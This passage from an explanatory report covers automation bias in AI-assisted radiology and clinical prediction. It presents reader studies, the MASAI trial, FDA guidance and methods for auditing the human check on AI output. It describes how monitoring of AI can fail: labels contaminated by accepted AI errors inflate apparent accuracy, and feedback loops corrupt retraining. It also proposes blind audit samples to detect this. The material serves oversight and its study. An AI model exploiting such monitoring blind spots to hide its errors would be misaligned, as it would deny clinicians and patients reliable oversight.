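|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns are q1 and q0. The groups hardly differ in q1, which would mostly determine the results of a study of an accurate product. If the suggestions had been right 95 per cent of the time and these rates had stayed the same, the inexperienced group would have scored 76.7 per cent overall and the very experienced group 80.5. The gap of nearly 26 points in the catch rate would account for only 1.3 points of the difference between those scores.

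The experiment has two important limits. The researchers made up the incorrect suggestions. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every film, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the advice from the difficulty of the 12 films.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues added the missing comparison and used real software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless vessel on half the scans. Each pair of figures below gives the result without AI and then with it.

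| Readers (three in each group) | Aneurysms found | Specificity | False marks where the reader was certain there was no aneurysm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69%, then 100% | 81%, then 66% | 19 of 30, then 7 |
| Moderately experienced | 97%, then 97% | 70%, then 79% | 18 of 30, then 14 |
| Very experienced | 94%, then 97% | 88%, then 94% | 19 of 30, then 19 |
| All | 88%, then 97% | 79%, then 79% | 56 of 90, then 40 |

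The bottom row shows that readers found more aneurysms with the software, at the same specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared), and took 43 seconds less per scan. The very experienced readers' ratings of the false marks did not shift overall. The inexperienced readers found every aneurysm with the software's help, but they became less certain about the harmless vessels it had marked and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of them instead of 9. Their specificity also fell, though this could be chance, since each group had only three people. The last column measures influence more than error, because a reader who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still has the right answer.

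Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Training would not remove that reason for following the AI. Many of the readers also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. The study tested only false marks, so it could not show whether they were right to worry so little.

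*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on cancers that the AI had missed, again with real software. Ten readers from England's public breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

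| Median share of cases the readers got right | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy films the AI wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |

The catch rate on missed cancers fell by almost half, while the catch rate on false alarms nearly doubled. Pooling all 28 errors would make q0 appear to fall only modestly, from about 46 to 39 per cent, and would hide the much larger drop for missed cancers. A validation study should therefore report q0 separately for missed disease and for false alarms.

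AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy film on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though the AI had wrongly marked three areas. The AI gave those areas low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. Practice may also have played a part, because everyone read the films without the AI first.

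The researchers also tracked the readers' eye movements. On cancers the AI had missed, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47), which suggests they searched a little less. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists several limitations, including the use of one manufacturer's software and the readers' limited experience of working with AI. Daily users of such a tool might trust it more, or might learn where it fails.

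These studies suggest that experience protects people better against false marks than against missing ones. An expert can look at a marked vessel and recognise it as harmless. When the AI marks nothing, she has no specific place to check and has to search the whole film as carefully as if she had no help. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced readers were likewise much less swayed by suggestions that were too high. The samples are small, but a hospital should not assume that its senior staff will catch the cancers its software misses.

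### When the advice changes what clinicians do

A clinician can judge a finding correctly and still choose the wrong next step. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, scored the two decisions separately. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written case reports, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one, so case difficulty can't explain the difference in results.

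| | Right category, with right and wrong estimates | Right next step, with right and wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 57.3%, 38.7% | 77.3%, 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 88.0%, 85.3% | 90.7%, 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' choice of next step suffered most. For cancers with a falsely low estimate, they chose the right step 48 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when the estimate was right. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues infer that trainees can describe a lesion accurately and still follow the AI on what to do about it.

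On the intermediate cases with wrong estimates, early-stage residents gave the right category in 13 of 25 responses but the right next step in only 10, so at least three responses combined a right category with a wrong step. The opposite was more common on the cancers, where at least eight of 25 responses combined a wrong category with the right step. A study that recorded only the category would have overestimated how often patients received the right care on the intermediate cases and underestimated it on the cancers.

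The residents read descriptions, not images. Every case came with an estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done unaided. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested subtler errors with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists showed automation bias on 36 per cent of the altered cases. The figure was about 17 per cent when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI, but by then the radiologists had already read the same films twice.

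Planted errors show how far advice can sway people, but they may give a misleading catch rate. A researcher can attach a wrong category to any film, even an easy one, whereas a real AI tends to fail on films that are hard for people too. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone were right on only 21 per cent of the healthy films that the AI had wrongly marked. A validation study should use the product's own mistakes wherever there are enough of them.

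### What the MASAI trial settles

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings. Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44 per cent, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one human reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

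| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference, about 82 cancers against 93, could be due to chance.

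The higher sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the cancers that surfaced later, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, this figure overstates the AI's benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis.

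For a screening programme like Sweden's, the trial shows whether AI can take over much of the second reader's work without letting more cancers through. It also puts the laboratory results in proportion. If an AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers, a 32-point fall in the readers' catch rate, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, means that readers miss about five more of those 15. The AI can more than offset that by flagging cancers that radiologists would have overlooked.

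None of these outcomes shows how often the radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong. Two invented programmes, each with 100 cancers, could have the same sensitivity of 80 per cent and very different human checks:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI finds | 70 | 80 |
| Of those, cancers the radiologists accept | 68 | 79 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 30 | 20 |
| Of those, cancers the radiologists catch | 12 (40%) | 1 (5%) |
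| Total found | 80 | 80 |

The difference matters when the AI gets worse. If a faulty update made it miss 20 more cancers in each programme and the radiologists' rates stayed the same, programme A would find about 69 cancers and programme B about 61. A trial of the original version would not have shown that B was more fragile.

### What US law requires

In the United States, some decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device because the law expects clinicians to check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets all four of these conditions:

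1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

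Software that analyses mammograms or brain scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device however well its output is explained. The fourth condition matters for tools that work from written records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains its reading of the law in non-binding guidance, currently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about what this version changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says FDA dropped two considerations, automation bias and time pressure, and so widened the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's approach to time-critical decisions is essentially unchanged.

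The guidance supports Covington. FDA no longer discusses time pressure under the third condition but does under the fourth. It recognises that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that urgency worsens the bias by leaving too little time to weigh other information. FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when deciding whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth condition.

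Part of the confusion came from the first version, which FDA issued on 6 January. A summary in the National Law Review noted that it still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third condition, perhaps by oversight. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript that includes the revision history, records the deletion of that wording. In March, two FDA officials confirmed the new position in a public presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), which lists time pressure under the fourth condition.

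FDA does not intend, for example, to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. This applies even if the software gives a single answer, as long as only one answer is clinically appropriate. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will oversee it as a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device. But Covington notes that FDA has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

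Another example is software that resembles the tool in the residents' experiment. It reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases. FDA treats it as a device because the clinician can't see exactly what information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors led to the recommendation.

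This legal test concerns whether clinicians can check the software, and FDA sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. It suggests only that some developers may need to test usability. Software could disclose everything FDA asks for while its users accept most of its wrong advice. A hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that a regulator has checked for this. It can't assume so for software regulated as a device either, because the guidance doesn't cover what evidence a device needs.

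### A protocol for testing the human check

A hospital, or a group of hospitals, can adapt the baseline study described earlier to test a product before introducing it:

1. Set the pass mark in advance: a minimum q0 for missed disease, a largest acceptable fall from the blind baseline, and limits for false alarms.
2. Fix the software version and its settings, and run it on archived cases with known outcomes.
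3. Build a test set that contains many of its real errors, both missed disease and false alarms, along with cases of each kind that it got right.
4. Recruit the clinicians who will use it, with enough in each experience group to report separately.
5. Have everyone judge half the cases blind and half with the AI. After a washout period of at least four weeks, swap the halves.
6. Record the diagnosis and the next step for every case.
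7. Report q0 and q1 separately for diseased and healthy patients, and for each experience group.

Clinicians should do the blind readings before they start using the product, because regular use may change how well they work without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The two halves should also contain similar numbers of AI errors.

The pass mark should follow from the harm the hospital is willing to accept. Suppose the AI finds F of 100 cancers and misses M, and that radiologists wrongly dismiss a share r of those it finds. If the hospital wants no more than L cancers missed in total, it needs

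q0 ≥ 1 − (L − r × F) / M

For example, an AI might miss 20 of 100 cancers, and radiologists might dismiss 2 of the 80 it finds. If the hospital will tolerate 12 misses in total, the radiologists must catch at least half of the cancers the AI misses. Setting this figure in advance prevents a buyer or manufacturer from choosing afterwards whichever measure improved.

Each experience group that will use the product should have to pass separately. In the aneurysm study, an average over all nine readers would have hidden the change among the inexperienced ones. If only the senior group passes, the hospital could restrict the tool to senior staff, or have junior staff record their own reading first. The hospital should also examine different kinds of error separately. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists reviewing an AI's marks corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms over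 large calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those over harmless masses.

The test needs more AI errors than a single hospital may have. In MASAI's AI group, screening and follow-up together found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI alone misses 15 per cent of cancers, finding 100 misses would take the records of more than 80,000 women. A small sample of errors gives a very uncertain result. Suppose the AI has no effect on q0, but readers change their answers on a fifth of the errors between the two readings, equally often in each direction. With one reading of each error in each condition, the 95 per cent margin on the change in q0 is about 9 percentage points with 100 errors and 18 with 25. A test with 25 errors could therefore fail to detect a 15-point fall in the catch rate. Adding readers helps less than adding errors, since readers tend to find the same films hard.

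Enriching the set with disease and AI errors also changes how people read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their readers' results with the decisions radiologists had made on the same 758 mammograms during ordinary screening. Those radiologists had found 61 per cent of the cancers and correctly cleared 98 per cent of the healthy women. Before any AI was involved, the study readers found 81 per cent of the cancers and cleared 67 per cent of the healthy women. They lacked earlier films and patient histories, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it.

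An enriched test will therefore tend to overstate how many missed cancers people would catch in routine work. Comparing blind and assisted readings of the same set removes only some of this distortion. Readers who see the AI fail repeatedly may trust it less than they would in practice, so the test may understate how much the AI lowers their catch rate. A product that fails the test is unlikely to do better in the clinic, but one that passes still needs a check at realistic rates. For this check, the hospital can scatter some of the same AI errors thinly through long lists of ordinary films, without telling readers how many there are, and compare q0 with the figure from the enriched set.

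## Monitor the system once the AI has influenced its own reference labels

Once an AI tool is in daily use, a hospital has the decisions its staff made with the AI's answer on the screen, but seldom an independent answer for every case. If it stores those decisions as the correct answers, every AI error that a person accepted will count as correct when the hospital scores the AI, retrains it and decides how far to rely on it.

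*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Ten were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because it was still in early validation. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologist's report and treat the report as the truth. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies accept the final report as a stand-in for the truth, though they note that such labels may be weaker than those from the original validation. They also say that users typically notice a diagnostic tool's failures before finalising a report. A department can't test this claim about the catch rate with reports that people wrote after seeing the AI's output.

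### How the score rises as the check weakens

In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 900 cases, but its apparent accuracy depends on whose labels the organisation uses.

| Labels treated as the truth | Apparent AI errors | Real AI errors among them | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 100 | 100 | 90.0% |
| The person's decisions with the tuned screen | 43 | 25 | 95.7% |
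| One person's blind judgments | 220 | 60 | 78.0% |

The tuned labels hide 75 of the AI's errors because the person accepted them. The blind labels make the AI look worse than it is, since 160 of its 220 apparent errors are the person's mistakes. Blind labels therefore need to be settled by an outcome or an adjudicator before they count as truth. An adjudicator who reviewed only the disagreements would overestimate the AI's accuracy at 94.0 per cent, even if he were always right, because he would never see the 40 errors that the person and the AI share.

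On yes-or-no questions, this apparent accuracy is the agreement rate, so it rises when people accept more of the AI's errors and reaches 100 per cent if they never override it. If staff become less careful and q0 falls from 25 to 10 per cent, the AI's apparent accuracy rises from 95.7 to 97.2 per cent. A manager may take the increase as a reason to shorten reviews, which could lower q0 again.

The score also falls only slightly when the AI gets worse. Each point of real accuracy that the AI loses lowers its apparent accuracy by q0 + q1 − 1 points, or 0.23 in this example. If its real accuracy fell from 90 to 80 per cent, its apparent accuracy would fall only from 95.7 to 93.4 per cent.

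Schroeder and colleagues found this inflation with Llama 3.1 as well as GPT-4. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that compared its current model with a possible replacement, using labels from people who had seen the current model's suggestions, would probably favour the current model.

### Incorporation bias and verification bias

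Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps set the reference standard that people use to judge the test. The 95.7 per cent figure above is an example. Verification bias arises when the test's result determines which cases people follow up.

Suppose an AI flags 80 of 100 cancers. The hospital biopsies every patient it flags but follows up only a tenth of the others. It will find the 80 cancers and about 2 of the 20 that the AI missed, so the AI's sensitivity will appear to be 98 per cent instead of 80. If the hospital chose that tenth at random, it can estimate the true figure by counting each cancer found there ten times, but this doesn't work if doctors chose the patients because they had symptoms.

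Both biases can affect the same record. A radiologist who has seen the AI's output decides whom to recall, only those patients have a biopsy, and the hospital records everyone else as healthy. The hospital can't later recover from these records what the radiologist would have decided without the AI. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* draws on 650 consecutive scans from a hospital group that already used the software, and radiologists had access to the AI's output when they wrote every report.

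### When the AI changes the outcome itself

A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer regardless of what the software marked. But when an AI predicts what will happen to a patient, staff may act on the prediction and change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can make a model look better or worse than it is.

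Their example of a self-fulfilling prediction concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. The opposite happens when an alarm predicts septic shock and prompt treatment prevents it. The alarm is then recorded as false, so the most useful models can appear the least accurate.

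Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling feedback loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted a death, the patient would receive only palliative care and die. Without this loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years. With the loop, the updated model did worse. In another test, the false alarm rate kept climbing with each update, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this. The AUC stayed steady because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. The loop was weaker when the simulated clinicians sometimes ignored the model.

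A second simulation study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared three statistical methods for finding the corrupted labels. On a credit-risk dataset, none did better than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was the crude one of discarding, before retraining, every new case that the model had predicted as positive. The paper also points out that a silent trial, in which the AI runs without showing staff its output, can't reveal this problem, because the loop starts only when people act on the output.

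A 2023 simulation by Vaid and colleagues, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems, covered the opposite loop, where treatment prevents the predicted outcome. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent specificity, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* adds that one model can spoil the data for another, as when an alarm that prevents sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that a later model would learn from. Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction influenced.

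Evidence from a working hospital points to a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and used the results to set up retraining simulations. The simulation closest to the real ward assumed that alerts prevented the bad outcome in about one in ten patients who would otherwise have had it. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 per cent, though the losses added up over time. The 2020 and 2022 simulations assumed that the AI had far more influence, so they show how bad the loop could become rather than its usual effect.

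A model can also do harm while its measured performance improves, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the two groups are equal in size and everyone used to receive treatment. Six-month survival was 60 per cent with slow-growing tumours, which the treatment doesn't help, and 40 per cent with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 20 per cent. These extra deaths double the gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

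Hospitals can sometimes correct for the outcomes that staff prevented. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the AI. It raises an alert for 100 patients, including 50 of those 60, and treatment saves 20 of them. The record then shows 30 deteriorations among the 100 patients with alerts and 10 among everyone else. The alerts therefore appear correct 30 per cent of the time instead of 50, and appear to catch 75 per cent of deteriorations instead of 83. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimates the missing deteriorations from how much more often staff now treat patients and how well the treatment works, then adds them back. In its simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the uncorrected share of deteriorations caught was off by about 40 per cent and the uncorrected share of correct alerts by about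 65 per cent. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the method requires the hospital to have recorded everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which no test can confirm.

Better training methods don't remove the need for clean data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) showed that repeatedly updating a risk score can make it worse in use even as the methods for fitting it improve. Outside medicine, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data it has influenced can make it both more useful and more biased.

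### A blind audit sample

The remedy is to keep a small stream of cases that the AI's answer can't contaminate:

1. Have software pick a random share of all new cases before anyone sees the AI's answer. Include the cases that the AI handles alone or passes as normal.
2. Let the usual overseer handle each case in the usual way, with the AI.
3. Have a second person judge the same case blind, and lock that answer.
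4. Settle every sampled case, including those on which everyone agrees, by a later outcome or by a panel that sees none of the earlier answers.
5. Calculate the AI's accuracy, the catch rate of the assisted decisions, and the catch rate of the blind judgments.
6. Keep these cases out of the training data, and don't use them to set thresholds.

The blind judgment should come from a second person because answering before seeing the AI's output changes how people use it. If the usual overseer had to answer first on audited cases only, the audit would measure a more careful process than the one in daily use. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2022 that clinicians record their opinion just before and just after seeing the prediction, for a random fraction of patients. This is a good way to measure the AI's influence on a clinician, but it doesn't measure the ordinary catch rate well.

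Ansari and colleagues discuss another design, which withholds the AI's output for randomly chosen patients, but object that this may put patients at risk once staff depend on the tool. The audit above avoids this risk because every patient still gets the usual care. But if staff acted on a prediction, the later outcome no longer shows whether the prediction was right, so the audit needs a panel or a correction like that of Ansari and colleagues.

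Hiding earlier answers from the panel matters even if the adjudicator is another AI. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 repeated the wrong label 66 per cent of the time when that label was hidden, and 82 per cent when it was shown. Random selection matters too, because reviewers who look only at cases an AI has flagged can't find the errors it missed. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models picked out doubtful labels for people to review. The paper proposes checking a random sample of unflagged items and doing a second review without the models' highlights.

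### How many cases the audit needs

The number of AI errors needed to estimate a catch rate within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, is

errors needed = 1.96² × q0(1 − q0) / m²

Estimating a catch rate near 25 per cent to within 10 points either way takes 72 AI errors. If the AI is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, the audit needs about 720 cases, or about one in 20 for a department with 15,000 cases a year. If the AI is wrong on 2 per cent, the audit needs 3,600. Detecting a change between two years takes more errors, because with 72 in each year the margin on the difference is about 14 points.

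An organisation can reduce the work by auditing more of the cases on which the AI is unsure, where errors are more common. Suppose the 1,000 cases divide like this:

| | AI unsure | AI confident | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors people catch with the tuned screen | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Catch rate | 35% | 10% | 25% |

The organisation can audit fewer cases by sampling the AI's unsure cases at a higher known rate than its confident ones and weighting the results. With about 230 unsure cases and 260 confident ones, each confident case has to count about three and a half times as much as an unsure one. The margin on the overall catch rate is again 10 points, but the audit needs 490 cases instead of 720, about a third fewer. Auditing only the unsure cases would cut the number by two-thirds, since 240 cases would produce 72 errors. But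 the resulting estimates, a 35 per cent catch rate and a 30 per cent AI error rate, would be biased because they would leave out the confident cases, whose errors people hardly ever catch.

### Combining a few trusted labels with many AI labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a much larger set of AI labels. To estimate an average, it takes

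estimate = average AI label on all cases + average of (trusted label − AI label) on the trusted cases

Suppose an AI labels 12 per cent of 100,000 online comments as toxic. Experts then label a random 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels. In that sample, the AI labels 12.5 per cent as toxic and the experts 9.5 per cent, so the estimate for all the comments is corrected down by 3 points, from 12 to 9 per cent. If the AI wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sample and missed 1 per cent, the margin of error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the experts' labels alone. Reaching 1.4 points with expert labels alone would take about 700 more of them.

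The method works even if the AI is biased, because the trusted labels measure the bias, but it fails if the experts could see the AI's answers. If they accept three-quarters of its errors, the correction shrinks from −3 points to −0.75, and the estimate becomes 11.25 per cent. The margin of error also shrinks, to 0.7 points, because the experts and the AI now rarely differ. The estimate looks twice as precise, but its range no longer includes the right answer, and labelling more comments the same way would only narrow that range further.

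The method does little to reduce the size of a catch-rate audit. The AI's labels don't show which of them are wrong, so nearly all of that information has to come from the trusted labels. The AI's confidence scores may help, as they do with oversampling.

### Warning signs between audits

An audit of 720 cases may take a year, and an organisation will want earlier signs of trouble. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes physicians' overrides among the things to monitor once a system is in use, and *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* includes human approval rates. US and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

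| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall while the AI's error rate is steady | People accept more of its errors | People make fewer mistaken overrides | q0 and q1 in the audit |
| Decisions get faster | People have stopped examining the case | Practice, a better screen or easier cases | q0 on fast and slow decisions |
| Readers become more alike | They are all following the same AI | Training has removed careless mistakes | Agreement among blind judgments |
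| The AI's measured accuracy jumps once people see its answers | Their labels have moved towards the AI's | Easier cases arrived at the same time | The AI's accuracy on audit labels |

The AI's error rate must come from independent labels. If it comes from assisted decisions, it will look steady, or even improve, as people accept more of the AI's errors.

Override rates can also change when people join or leave the team. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's entries from tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative attitude to AI corrected it more often. They missed fewer of its errors but also changed more correct entries. If a few sceptics leave a team, its override rate may fall even though nobody has become less careful.

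Neither a faster nor a slower pace reliably shows whether annotators are still judging independently. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators moved strongly towards GPT-4's labels when they saw its suggestions, yet they took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 without suggestions. They also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. A team may therefore have stopped judging independently even if its pace hasn't changed.

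In 2020, Adam and colleagues proposed a simple test based on the jump in measured accuracy. It calculates the share of recorded positives that the AI had predicted, and compares that share before and after staff began using the AI. A significant rise suggests that the AI's errors are turning into labels. The test won't detect the opposite loop, in which staff prevent the predicted outcomes, because that makes the share fall.

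When readers become more alike, the organisation can look for the cause by comparing their blind judgments, made without seeing the AI's answer, with those from the baseline study. If the blind judgments still differ as much as they did then, the way the screen shows the AI's answer is probably causing the agreement, and hiding that answer until people have given their own should restore the differences. If the blind judgments have also converged, the organisation should check whether they have converged on the AI's errors. People may have learned to make the same mistakes as the AI even when they can't see its answer, and changing the screen won't undo that.
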